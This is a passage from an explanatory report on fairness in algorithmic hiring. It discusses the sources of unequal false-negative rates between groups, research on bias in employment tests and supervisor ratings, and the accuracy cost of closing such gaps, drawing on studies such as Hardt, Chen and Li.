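| A penalty on a proxy for the group | Group members outperform others with the same score | Retrain without the proxy | The model's design |

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, adapted an older method of splitting up prediction error so that it could explain gaps between groups. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Now take a qualified applicant whom the employer's actual model rejects. Roughly speaking, there are three possibilities:

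- Noise: even the best possible rule would reject this applicant, because on the available features the applicant looks like people who are mostly unqualified.
- Bias: the best possible rule would pass the applicant, but most of the retrained models would not. The model may be too simple to fit this group. (Bias in this statistical sense has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance: most of the retrained models would pass the applicant, and this one doesn't because of the particular examples in its training sample.

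Chen and colleagues prove that a group's expected false-negative rate is the sum of a noise term, a bias term and a variance term, with weights that allow for models that depart from the majority and happen to be right. The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

In the two-group example, noise accounts for all 33 missed candidates, provided that 0.3 is the best estimate the features allow. When the groups differ in noise, a model using the same features can close the gap only by having more bias or variance than the best possible rule. In that situation, the accuracy argument is right about the trade-off. But differences in noise, bias and variance can cancel each other out, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model has no problem with bias or variance.

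### Too few examples from the group

Variance generally falls as the training sample grows, and a learning curve shows how fast. Chen and colleagues assume that, for large enough samples, a group's error follows

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is what would remain with unlimited data. Suppose group A's false-negative rate is steady at 25% and group B's is 0.30 + 3/√n. With 100 examples from group B the rate is 60%, with 400 it is 45%, and with 1,600 it is 37.5%. It never falls below 30%. Of the 35-point gap at 100 examples, 30 points come from the small sample and five do not. To draw such a curve, an employer retrains the model on random subsets of its data and tests each version on the same applicants, whom it has kept out of training.

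Chen and colleagues trained models on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap in false-negative rates between women and men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. With their main training set of about 26,000 people, the model missed 44.8% (±6.4 points) of high-earning women and 38.8% (±2.6 points) of high-earning men, so chance could explain the remaining gap. They projected that with unlimited data, the gap would be about four points. They projected that the gap in false-positive rates would stay at about eight points, so more data would not have reduced it.

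A group's small size isn't enough to diagnose this problem. In the same paper, a model predicted deaths in intensive care for patients of whom 71% were White and 3% Hispanic, and its error rate was lowest for the Hispanic patients. Base rates didn't explain the pattern either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

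If the minority group's false-negative rate is still falling as training examples from that group are added, the gap comes partly from the data the employer or its vendor chose to collect. They could reduce it by collecting more examples, although this may be expensive.

### Features that predict less well

If the curves flatten out at different levels, more examples of the same kind won't close the gap. The features may be less informative about one group. For instance, an unbroken employment record might help distinguish good workers from poor ones among people who have never had to leave work to care for relatives, but be much less useful for people who have.

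One way to find the weakness is to look for types of applicant where the gap is unusually large. Among managers and executives in the census data, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the available variables explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women, and that dividing managers into finer categories might help.

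Overall error would not reveal this weakness. By one estimate, noise accounted for errors on 10% to 19% of men and 4% to 7% of women, but few of the women were high earners. Outside management, 9% of women were high earners, compared with 26% of men.

Without further assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to measure noise correctly, even with a very large sample. An employer can show that a new feature reduces the gap, but it can't prove that no feature would, only that it tried the obvious ones. There is also more room for improvement than employers once thought. Sackett (2021) lowered earlier estimates of the average correlation with job performance by 0.10 to 0.20 for most of the leading selection methods, and found that structured interviews predicted performance best.

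### Biased outcome labels

A model trained on biased ratings can look calibrated because the employer checks its scores against the same ratings. Suppose 21 of group B's 70 low scorers are rated as good workers, but assessors who marked their work without knowing who did it would rate 35 as good. Candidates with a score of 0.3 then have a 50% chance of being good workers, and the false-negative rate is 35 out of 59, or 59%, instead of 47%.

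More data and better features can make the problem worse, since they help the model match the ratings more closely. Chen and colleagues' split doesn't detect it, because it takes the labels as correct. An employer should therefore check its labels before looking for other causes.

Some labels contain more bias than others. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, Castilla (2008) studied the personnel records of a large service organisation and found that women and minority employees received less pay growth than white men with the same performance scores. A model trained to predict salary growth there would learn this disparity as well as any bias in the scores themselves.

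### A score that penalises a proxy

A proxy is a feature associated with group membership, such as a postcode, a college or a turn of phrase. Suppose 20 of group B's 70 low scorers have an 80% chance of being qualified, but the tool took half a point off their scores because they studied abroad. The other 50 have the 30% chance that their scores imply. We would then expect 31 of the 70 (16 plus 15) to be qualified, or 44%, compared with 30% of group A's low scorers.

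The score contains an error, which the employer can find by comparing outcomes at the same score. Removing the penalty would reduce the false-negative rate from 56% (31 out of 55) to 27%. In the work-sample example, 20 strong candidates were also hidden among the 70, but the average of 30% was correct and the score only lacked information.

To test for a suspected proxy, an employer can retrain the model without it and see whether group B's scores rise while predictions of job performance get no worse. Other features may carry the same information, so seeing no change after removing one feature doesn't rule out a proxy. Good calibration doesn't rule one out either, since the imaginary tool that scored every carpenter by race alone was perfectly calibrated. The employer should also check how well the score separates good workers from poor ones within group B.

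A model can also be too simple without penalising any particular feature. If performance rises steadily with a test score in group A but levels off in group B, a single straight line may fit A well and B badly. Chen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same features have the same noise, so comparing the gap between groups in each model can show whether the model's design is a cause. When they trained a separate model for each group, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from, so this is not a reliable fix.

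### Do employment tests underrate minority workers?

Personnel psychologists have studied part of this problem, which they call differential prediction, for more than 50 years. They fit a line relating test scores to job performance in each group and compare it with the line for everyone to see whether the test over- or underpredicts the group's performance. A score that penalises a proxy for group membership would underpredict that group's performance.

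Most of the evidence shows that ability tests slightly overpredict Black workers' performance. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* details the 72 GATB studies, which covered 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority workers. The common line overpredicted performance by a median of 0.13 standard deviations for Black workers with average scores for their group, 0.18 for those one standard deviation above that average, and 0.05 for those one standard deviation below it. A screen's false negatives are low scorers, and the test was closest to calibrated for them. On this evidence, the GATB's unequal false-negative rates resulted mainly from different score distributions and weak prediction, as in the two-group example.

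Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) challenged the consensus in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. They simulated almost 16 billion samples and concluded that the standard procedure often fails to detect different slopes in the regression lines and can indicate overprediction where there is none. Berry and Zhao (2015) responded in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* with a method that avoids the disputed test, and still found that ability tests usually overpredict Black workers' job performance.

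Unreliable scores explain some of the overprediction. A test score is partly luck, so people with the same score tend to differ in true ability, each being closer to their own group's average. The equations that Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, derive show how much difference this makes. If nothing else differs between the groups,

distance between the lines = slope for true ability × (1 − reliability) × difference in average ability

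With a difference of one standard deviation, a validity of 0.3 and a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9, the distance is 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations. In the GATB studies the median distance was about 0.24. These figures suggest that imperfect reliability causes less than half of the overprediction, although Gottfredson called it the main cause. Other possible causes include biased ratings and differences in qualities that affect performance but that the test doesn't measure.

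The results for Hispanic workers depend heavily on method. Berry and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests underpredicted these workers' performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021) used 119 studies that each measured everything the calculation needs, and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20. The earlier analysis had combined figures from different sets of studies and corrected them differently. The newer approach seems sounder because it takes all its figures from the same studies, but its estimates still vary widely depending on the corrections.

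College admissions research has the largest samples. Aguinis and Culpepper compared Black and white students in 247 college cohorts, and Latino and white students in 264. In every cohort, the best model gave the groups regression lines that differed in both slope and height. This difference doesn't show that colleges underrate minority students. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), which the College Board funded, analysed the same College Board data and concluded that the bias was small and consisted of overprediction.

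### Is the test less informative about Black workers?

A test can also predict performance less accurately for one group without systematically underrating that group. In the 72 GATB studies, the average correlation between score and rated performance was 0.19 for nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, so the test was nearly useless for choosing among them. In a later meta-analysis, Berry and colleagues found a smaller gap between the correlations in employment settings, 0.19 against 0.16.

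Roth, Le and colleagues, in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, argue that much of this difference may arise because researchers usually study people whom employers have already hired. If Black applicants score lower on average, applying the same cutoff to everyone removes more of them and leaves a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation even if the test predicts equally well for all applicants. When Roth and colleagues applied a cutoff that passed 80% of the applicants for an administrative job, the spread of scores fell to 64% of its original size for Black applicants and 75% for white applicants. They also cite a calculation in which a true correlation of 0.5 in both groups would appear as 0.31 among the white people hired and 0.23 among the Black people hired.

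This could account for the differences found in employment and education, but not for those in military studies, where the correlations were 0.34 for white personnel and 0.17 for Black personnel. An employer that finds a weaker correlation among its minority staff should therefore repeat the comparison on applicants before it concludes that the features are the cause.

### The dispute about supervisors' ratings

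Almost all of the GATB evidence uses supervisors' ratings to measure performance. If supervisors rate Black workers lower than their work deserves, a test that seems to overpredict their performance may be predicting it correctly, or even underpredicting it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies of white raters and 14 of Black raters. On average, both groups rated workers of their own race higher, by similar amounts (the average correlations between race and rating were 0.183 for white raters and −0.220 for Black raters). The difference was larger where Black workers were a small part of the workforce. Unless the two groups were rating workers who really differed, at least one group must have been biased, but we can't tell from the averages which group it was.

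The National Academies committee gave some weight to a second review, by Ford and colleagues (1986). Across 53 studies, the correlation between race and performance was 0.21 on objective measures and 0.20 on ratings. Ford and colleagues inferred that rater bias couldn't be the only reason for the difference in ratings. But the results varied by type of objective measure. On tests of job knowledge and similar cognitive measures, the difference between the races was larger than in the ratings. On direct measures of work, such as units produced, accidents and customer complaints, the correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.22 for ratings of the same kind of performance. An employer that cares about output could therefore reasonably conclude that ratings exaggerate the gap.

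In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) re-examined the data and called it a mistake to believe that ratings are free of racial bias. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* found, across 25 studies, that ratings correlated more strongly with measured work performance for Black workers than for white ones. This doesn't rule out bias, because a supervisor who took one point off every Black worker's rating would not change that correlation.

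Rotundo and Sackett (1999), in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, asked whether ability tests appear unbiased only because most raters are white. They found no evidence that the slope relating test scores to performance ratings differed between Black and white workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the two main analyses had only a 10% and a 5% chance of detecting a difference, despite including more than 17,000 white workers. That criticism is fair for the first analysis, where the correlations were 0.15 for white and 0.10 for Black workers. In the second they were 0.15 and 0.14, so there was little to detect. Even equal slopes would not rule out a supervisor who marks every Black worker down by the same amount. *Differential Prediction* (2008), a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that detecting rating bias requires modelling the race of the rater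 and the race of the worker together. Many employers have too few minority supervisors to do this.

Objective measures avoid the problem, and at least one study that used them found the opposite for the GATB. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* compared test scores with measured performance for 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer. The test predicted performance better for Black workers than for white ones, and a common cutoff underpredicted how well Black applicants would do. Results from one manufacturer can't overturn 72 studies, but they show why an employer can't defend its own tool by citing the general finding of overprediction.

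## What it costs to equalise false-negative rates with the same score

Suppose an employer has checked its outcome labels and confirmed that its score is calibrated and doesn't penalise a proxy for group membership, but its tool still misses qualified people in one group more often. If the employer keeps the same score, it can close the gap only by passing people it would have rejected or rejecting people it would have passed. If it had chosen its cutoff only for accuracy, either change will make the tool less accurate, so this part of the accuracy argument is mathematically correct.

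### Why closing the gap lowers accuracy

Take an applicant whose chance of being qualified is p. Passing that applicant is the correct decision with probability p, and rejecting is correct with probability 1 − p. Passing instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Accepting an applicant whose probability p of being qualified is below 0.5, rather than rejecting them, reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 1 − 2p. Rejecting an applicant whose p is above 0.5 reduces it by 2p − 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives the better choice for each applicant, so no other rule based on the same score can have higher expected accuracy.

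In the two-group example, where applicants score either 0.8 or 0.3, the tool classifies 149 of 200 people correctly, or 74.5%. It misses 20% of the qualified people in group A and 47% of those in group B. To bring group B's rate down to 20%, the employer has to find 12 more qualified people among the 70 group B applicants it rejected. Three in ten of them are qualified, so it has to pass 40, including 28 who are unqualified. On average, passing each of the 40 lowers the number of correct decisions by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, or 16 in total, and accuracy falls to 66.5%.

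The loss in accuracy depends on how many people the employer has to add and how far below 50% their chances of being qualified are. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the loss was only 0.3 percentage points because the employer added 15 people, each with a 40% chance of being qualified.

The proof requires p to be the true probability that a candidate is qualified. If 60% of group B's low scorers were qualified, passing them would make the tool more accurate.

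The same holds for the cost-based threshold described earlier, whatever the costs of the two errors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for judges deciding whom to detain before trial. They show that requiring equal pass rates or equal false-positive rates generally leads to a different threshold for each group, which lowers the total value. The same reasoning applies to false-negative rates.

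### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues explain how to choose those thresholds at the lowest cost:

1. For each group, calculate the share of qualified people and the share of unqualified people who would pass at every possible threshold. Plotting one against the other gives the group's ROC curve.
2. Choose a target, such as passing 80% of qualified people, and find the threshold in each group that meets it.
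3. Add up the cost of the errors at those thresholds.
4. Repeat for other targets and keep the cheapest.

The employer doesn't have to retrain its model. It needs only the scores, groups and outcomes of past applicants. Where many applicants share a score, as in the two-group example, it draws lots among them. A 1991 law bans American employers from adjusting test scores by race, but they can still use the calculation to find out how much accuracy they would lose by closing a gap.

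Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from anyone with more than an 82% chance of keeping up with their debts, and compared four rules with using the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
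| Equal pass rates | 69.8% |

Moving from a single threshold for all groups to equal opportunity cost this lender 6.5% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds cost far more because it forced the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

Hardt and colleagues argue from incentives that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction to the decision-maker. A company that only wants profit may not bother learning to classify a small group well. Under equal opportunity, it has to be more lenient towards groups it predicts badly, so it loses money on its poor predictions.

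The two-group example supports the point about incentives. Suppose again that a short work sample would pick out 20 strong candidates among group B's low scorers. The work sample adds 12 correct decisions for an employer interested only in accuracy, but 28 for an employer that must keep group B's false-negative rate at 20% or below, because that employer no longer has to pass 40 people to find 12 strong ones. Hardt and colleagues recommend separate thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

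But the lender can make more loans. An employer with a limited number of interviews can't avoid the loss that way, and some of it falls on other applicants.

### Is accuracy the right measure of cost?

If 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and a tool passes 100 applicants, including 35 of the qualified ones, it makes 65 false positives and 15 false negatives. Its accuracy is 92%, lower than the 95% achieved by rejecting everyone. The tool is better than rejecting everyone only if missing a qualified candidate is more than 65/35, or about 1.9, times as bad as a wasted interview.

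Accuracy can also favour the worst way of closing a gap. Here are three ways to equalise the false-negative rates in the two-group example.

| | People passed | Qualified people found | False-negative rate, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 72 | 20% and 47% | 74.5% |
| Pass 40 more from B | 130 | 84 | 20% and 20% | 66.5% |
| Give about 13 of A's places to B | 90 | 65 | 38% and 38% | 67.8% |
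| Reject 20 more from A | 70 | 56 | 47% and 47% | 68.5% |

The last option is the most accurate of the three, but it turns away 16 qualified people in group A and helps nobody in group B. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues call this levelling down in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024). An employer that asked its software for the most accurate rule with equal false-negative rates would get this option.

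Employers pass more people through screening than they would if their aim were accuracy. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed the records of eight US technology firms. A typical job drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the screen, seven got past the first interview and two received offers. If getting past the first interview counts as being qualified, those who passed the screen had on average a 19% chance of being qualified, and the weakest presumably had less. A screen that maximised accuracy would have passed only people with a chance above 50%. These firms held 29 unsuccessful interviews to find seven people, so they acted as if missing a qualified candidate were at least four times as bad as wasting an interview.

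With that weighting, passing the 40 extra people in group B is worthwhile, because avoiding 12 missed candidates outweighs 28 wasted interviews. The break-even point is 28/12, or about 2.3 wasted interviews per missed candidate. But the same weighting would also justify passing group A's 40 low scorers, and the tool would then screen nobody out.

Passing only group B's low scorers therefore requires weighing errors differently for each group, as with the carpenters' adjusted scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that using a single threshold means assuming that errors are equally bad for everyone, which may be false. Long accepts that separate thresholds can be justified, and even required, if errors do more harm to the members of one group. He adds that this justification doesn't depend on the groups' base rates. An employer could defend passing only group B's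 low scorers by counting a missed candidate as being as bad as three wasted interviews in group B and two in group A, but it would need evidence that being missed is worse for people in group B.

### When the number of interviews is fixed

Many employers can't interview 40 more people. Suppose the employer has k places and Q qualified applicants, and the tool finds TP of them. The other k − TP places go to unqualified people, and the tool misses Q − TP qualified ones, so

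total cost = (k − TP) × cost of a false positive + (Q − TP) × cost of a false negative

Once the number of interviews is fixed, the tool can change only the number of true positives (TP). However the two kinds of error are weighted, the best rule is the one that finds the most qualified people, which is also the most accurate. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove this in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* for any set of rules that use the same number of places. The objections to accuracy are therefore much weaker in this case, because the tool can't reject everyone. Accuracy is still a bad guide to how many interviews to hold.

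With 90 places, the employer can equalise the two groups' false-negative rates only by taking about 13 places from people in group A who scored 0.8 and giving them to people in group B who scored 0.3. About 11 qualified people in group A lose an interview and four in group B gain one. This weakens the claim that equal opportunity moves the burden to the decision-maker. The employer gets a weaker shortlist, but the 11 people in group A also bear some of the burden, and they have no more power to improve the tool than group B had.

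The size of the loss depends heavily on the number of places.

| Interview places | Most qualified people the score can find | Found with equal false-negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 36 | 36 |
| 70 | 56 | 56 |
| 90 | 72 | 65 |
| 130 | 84 | 84 |

With 45 places, the employer has to choose among 90 people who all scored 0.8. It can expect 36 qualified people whichever 45 it picks, so it can equalise the rates without losing accuracy by choosing about 26 from group A and 19 from group B. With 130 places, it passes all 90 high scorers and has 40 places left for people who scored 0.3. It can expect 12 of those 40 to be qualified even if they all come from group B. The fall in accuracy from 74.5% to 66.5% comes entirely from lengthening the shortlist, not from whom the employer adds to it. Goethals and colleagues argue that some earlier estimates of how much fairness requirements reduce accuracy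 may have mixed the effect of selecting more or fewer people with the effect of selecting different ones.

Real scores have fewer exact ties, but near-ties work almost as well. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) used group thresholds in four public policy settings, each with a fixed number of places. The thresholds removed the gap in true-positive rates in most cases, and any loss of accuracy was negligible, smaller than the models' ordinary variation from one period to the next. The paper suggests that when needs far exceed resources, there are many equally good ways to fill the list. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) describes how to test this properly, by setting the thresholds on one cohort and measuring the results on a later one. An employer could do the same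 with successive rounds of hiring.

When places are scarce, Goethals and colleagues found the cost to be negligible only if the base rate was much higher than the share of people selected and the model predicted well. A job with many more qualified applicants than interviews meets the first condition, while a specialist job with few qualified applicants may not.

They also found that equal opportunity lowered the share of selected people who were truly positive cases by an average of 0 to 1.4 percentage points on six datasets, ranging from census incomes to photographs of skin conditions. These averages probably understate the drop for hiring, because they cover every selection rate from 1% to 100%. On four of the six datasets, the drop was largest at low selection rates, where most employers operate, and at 100% there is no drop because everyone is selected. None of the datasets was about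 hiring.

Requiring exact equality between groups can make a selection rule miss many more of the people it should find. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) compares rules that could select no more than 25% of people. On medical data about diabetes, its own method found 43.5% of the positive cases, with a gap between groups of 0.9 points. Exact equalized odds found 24.0%, slightly fewer than random selection would. On data about American defendants, the paper's method found 40.9%, but with a gap of 31.7 points, while equalized odds again did no better than chance. Equalized odds is a stricter requirement than equal false-negative rates, so these figures don't measure the effect of equalising false-negative rates alone. The diabetes result still suggests that before eliminating a gap of one or two points, an employer should find out how many more qualified candidates it would miss by doing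 so.

### A group the score can barely predict

If the number of interviews is fixed, equalising false-negative rates causes the largest drop in qualified people interviewed when the score is informative about one group and nearly useless for another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 50 qualified people, and the employer can interview 50 people in total. In the first group, the score singles out 50 applicants, 40 of whom are qualified. In the second, the score is uninformative, so any applicant has a 5% chance of being qualified.

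The employer finds 40 qualified people if it gives all 50 places to the first group. To equalise the false-negative rates, it has to give about 47 of those places to the second group, and it then finds only about five qualified people in total. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that there is no limit to the ratio between these two totals. Goethals and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they added random noise to the disadvantaged group's data, which increased the loss from equal opportunity faster than the loss from equal pass rates.

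Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker standard, achievable equal opportunity. It compares the number of qualified people found in each group with the number the tool could have found if that group had received every place. In this example, those maximums are 40 and 2.5. Splitting the places equally finds half of each maximum, or about 21 qualified people in total. With two groups, selection under this standard always finds at least half as many qualified people as the best unrestricted rule.

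Limiting the loss is useful, but this standard does so by leaving out the people whom the tool can't identify. The tool can meet the standard while still missing about 49 of the 50 qualified people in the second group. An employer would also have less reason to collect better information about that group, and that incentive was the main attraction of Hardt and colleagues' version. When equal opportunity would reduce the number of qualified people found from 40 to five, the sensible conclusion is that the employer shouldn't use this score to screen the second group at all.

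### When an interview follows the screen

Most of these calculations treat passing the screen as the final decision, although an interview usually follows. Xu and Zhang argue in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that the interview should affect which candidates the tool passes, as well as how many.

Alice and Bob are imaginary applicants. Alice's future performance will probably be close to 5. Bob's is equally likely to be around 3 or around 6, so his average is 4.5. An employer hiring directly from the score should choose Alice. But if an interviewer will reject anyone below 4.5, the average performance after passing the interview is 5.5 for Alice and 6.1 for Bob. The interview removes most of the risk of advancing Bob. However, he would fail it half the time and Alice about 31% of the time, so preferring him makes sense only if interviews are fairly cheap.

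This matters for missed candidates because an applicant with a low average score may have an uncertain score. A tool that ranks people by their average will reject Bob, and a group it predicts less precisely will have more people like him.

Xu and Zhang also simulated algorithms that had to keep the impact ratio above a set level without seeing anyone's race. Such an algorithm in effect ranks people by

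expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

where λ grows as the required ratio rises. It can therefore prefer a weaker applicant who resembles a typical minority applicant to a stronger minority applicant who doesn't. When the algorithm made the final choice, the average performance of the people selected was 17.7% lower than under an ideal rule that could see race. When the algorithm only screened people for interviews, the loss was 1.77%. On data about 7,890 employees of a Fortune 500 company, an algorithm designed for screening needed 6% to 14% fewer interviews than one designed for final selection to reach the same quality. That test assumed perfect interviewers, and both tests constrained pass rates instead of false-negative rates. Still, they suggest that an employer will overestimate the cost of closing a gap at the screening stage if it treats every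 pass as a hire.

### Why equal shortlists may not change who is hired

A later interview can also undo the change. Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied a common policy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. If fewer women apply, the employer has to use a lower screening threshold for them, so the shortlisted women have lower average scores than the men. The effect on hiring depends on how closely the hiring manager's judgement follows the screening score. If the two are unrelated, women make up half of those hired. If they are identical, the manager rejects the women whom the lower threshold added, and the policy has no effect.

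To estimate the overlap, they trained one model to predict the firms' screening decisions and another to predict who got past the first interview, using 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs to 0.49 in finance. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

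| | Women among applicants | On the shortlist | Past the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis call the improvement modest, which seems a little harsh. About half of the increase on the shortlist remained after the interview, and in engineering the share of women rose by more than half. But none of the firms adopted the policy in the study, and the simulation assumes that managers judge men and women alike and don't change their behaviour in response.

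Any lower threshold for one group can have this problem, including one that equalises false-negative rates rather than shortlists. Suppose that in the two-group example the employer passes the 40 extra people from group B. Interviewers look for much the same things as the tool, so they recognise 90% of the qualified people who scored 0.8 but only half of those who scored 0.3. The tool now misses 20% of qualified people in each group, but over both stages the employer misses 28% in group A and 39% in group B. Without the extra places, it would have missed 52% in group B. The change therefore helps, but it leaves an 11-point gap that the tool's equal rates don't show.

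Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest shortlisting equal numbers of men and women whom the manager is likely to rate similarly. In their simulations, this produced the largest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. The study had no usable performance records from the firms, so its quality figures come from artificial data built on assumed correlations. Requiring equalised odds changed little, because the screening model's error rates were already almost the same for men and women, and equalising error rates does not correct a shortage of women among the applicants.

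An employer can estimate the overlap by correlating screening scores with interview ratings. The employer should include a random sample of rejected applicants, because the correlation among people who passed the screen will usually be too low.

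## Whether a different model can miss fewer people without losing accuracy

An employer has to give up accuracy to close a gap only if it keeps the same score and already uses it in the most accurate way. It can instead change the score by collecting more information about applicants or by building a different model from the information it has.

### Adding a feature

In the two-group example, the tool gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.3 and misses 20% of the qualified people in group A and 47% of those in group B. Suppose the employer adds a short skills exercise that is slightly less informative than the work sample described earlier. The exercise splits group B's 70 low scorers into 20 people with a 75% chance of being qualified and 50 with a 12% chance. It provides no new information about people in group A.

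| Group B (100 applicants, 45 qualified) | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 30 | 50 |
| Qualified and passed | 24 | 39 |
| Missed candidates | 21 | 6 |
| Unqualified and passed | 6 | 11 |
| False-negative rate | 47% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 83% |

With the new model, accuracy across both groups rises from 74.5% to 79.5%. Lowering the threshold for group B instead would have reduced accuracy to 66.5% and missed more of that group's qualified people than the new model does. Group A now has the higher false-negative rate.

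If the employer knows the true probabilities, an extra feature can't make its best rule less accurate, because the employer could ignore it. The feature makes the rule more accurate only if it moves somebody across the threshold. Suppose the exercise had split the 70 into 20 people with a 45% chance and 50 with a 24% chance. Everyone would still be below 50%, so the most accurate rule would still reject all 70. But the exercise would let the employer reduce the gap with less loss of accuracy. If the employer passed the 20 stronger people, it would find nine more qualified candidates and make two fewer correct decisions. Without the exercise, it would have to pass 30 people to find nine more, and would make 12 fewer correct decisions.

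The result is similar when the number of interviews is fixed. With 90 places, the 90 people who score 0.8 still fill them all, so the exercise changes nothing for an employer that cares only about accuracy. But an employer that wants equal false-negative rates can now move about nine places from group A to people in group B who are nearly as likely to be qualified. On average, the move loses less than half a qualified person, compared with about seven before.

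Real features are less reliable than the one in this example. The employer has to use data from past applicants to estimate what the exercise predicts, and with few examples from group B, the estimate may be wrong. The exercise also takes time, which may deter some applicants.

### A personality test in 1,363 stores

Between June 1999 and June 2000, a US retail chain gave managers across its stores more information about job applicants. Managers had been hiring on the basis of a short paper form and an interview. The chain replaced the form with an electronic application that included a 100-item personality test, and sent managers each applicant's result with a red, yellow or green code. Managers still held interviews, but the chain strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the bottom quarter of scores, and fewer than 1% of the people hired came from that group. In *Will Job Testing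 Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) compared changes in hiring between stores that got the test at different times.

Minority applicants scored significantly lower on the chain's hiring test, but using the test did not change the racial mix of hires. New hires stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the improvement was large among both minority and other workers. Autor and Scarborough argue that the test rated minority applicants no lower than managers had in their informal judgements. It therefore helped managers choose better within each group without shifting jobs between groups.

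This is good evidence that a test with a large score gap between groups need not reduce minority hiring, but weaker evidence about missed candidates. If the test and the managers had been equally biased, the racial mix of hires would also have stayed the same, and both would have rejected too many qualified minority applicants. Autor and Scarborough think it more plausible that neither was biased, but that conclusion relies on a simulation. They also measured how long workers stayed rather than how well they performed, in jobs where half of all workers left within 99 days.

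Unicru, which supplied both the test and the data, had an interest in the result. A 2005 draft by Autor and Scarborough lists Scarborough as working there. But the data agreement required only that the conclusions be factually accurate, and Autor chose which retailer to study.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

The retailer compared a test with informal hiring, but an employer that already uses a model needs to know whether another model would do better. *Hiring as Exploration* provides the most useful evidence on this. Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 firm's hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained two models on the 2,617 applicants, out of 48,719, whom recruiters had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then used each model to choose from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, picking as many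 people each month as the recruiters had. A good choice was someone who would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

One was a conventional supervised model. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired from their education, work history, race, sex and other details, and chose the people with the highest estimates. It was only moderately accurate, ranking an interviewee the firm hired above one it didn't 64% of the time.

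The exploring model started from the same estimates but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is greater for people whose details are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a familiar background, an estimated chance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while a second has an unusual background, an estimated chance of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.08. The supervised model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model scores the first at 0.34 and the second at 0.41.

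The reason for doing this is to learn. If people with an unusual background do well at interview, the model raises its estimate for others like them, and if they do badly it lowers it. Both models could update after every 100 applicants, but only the exploring model went looking for people it knew little about. (As the study used old records, the models could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed.)

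| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of people chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of people chosen whom the firm would hire (yield) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants, so the supervised model chose them at roughly a third of their share of the pool and the exploring model at almost twice that share. Li and colleagues estimated the models' yields by reweighting the outcomes of people whom recruiters had interviewed. Two other checks were consistent with these estimates. Among interviewed applicants, those with high model scores were more likely to be hired, but the kinds of applicant recruiters preferred were not. High scorers also did better among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient screener handled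 their application.

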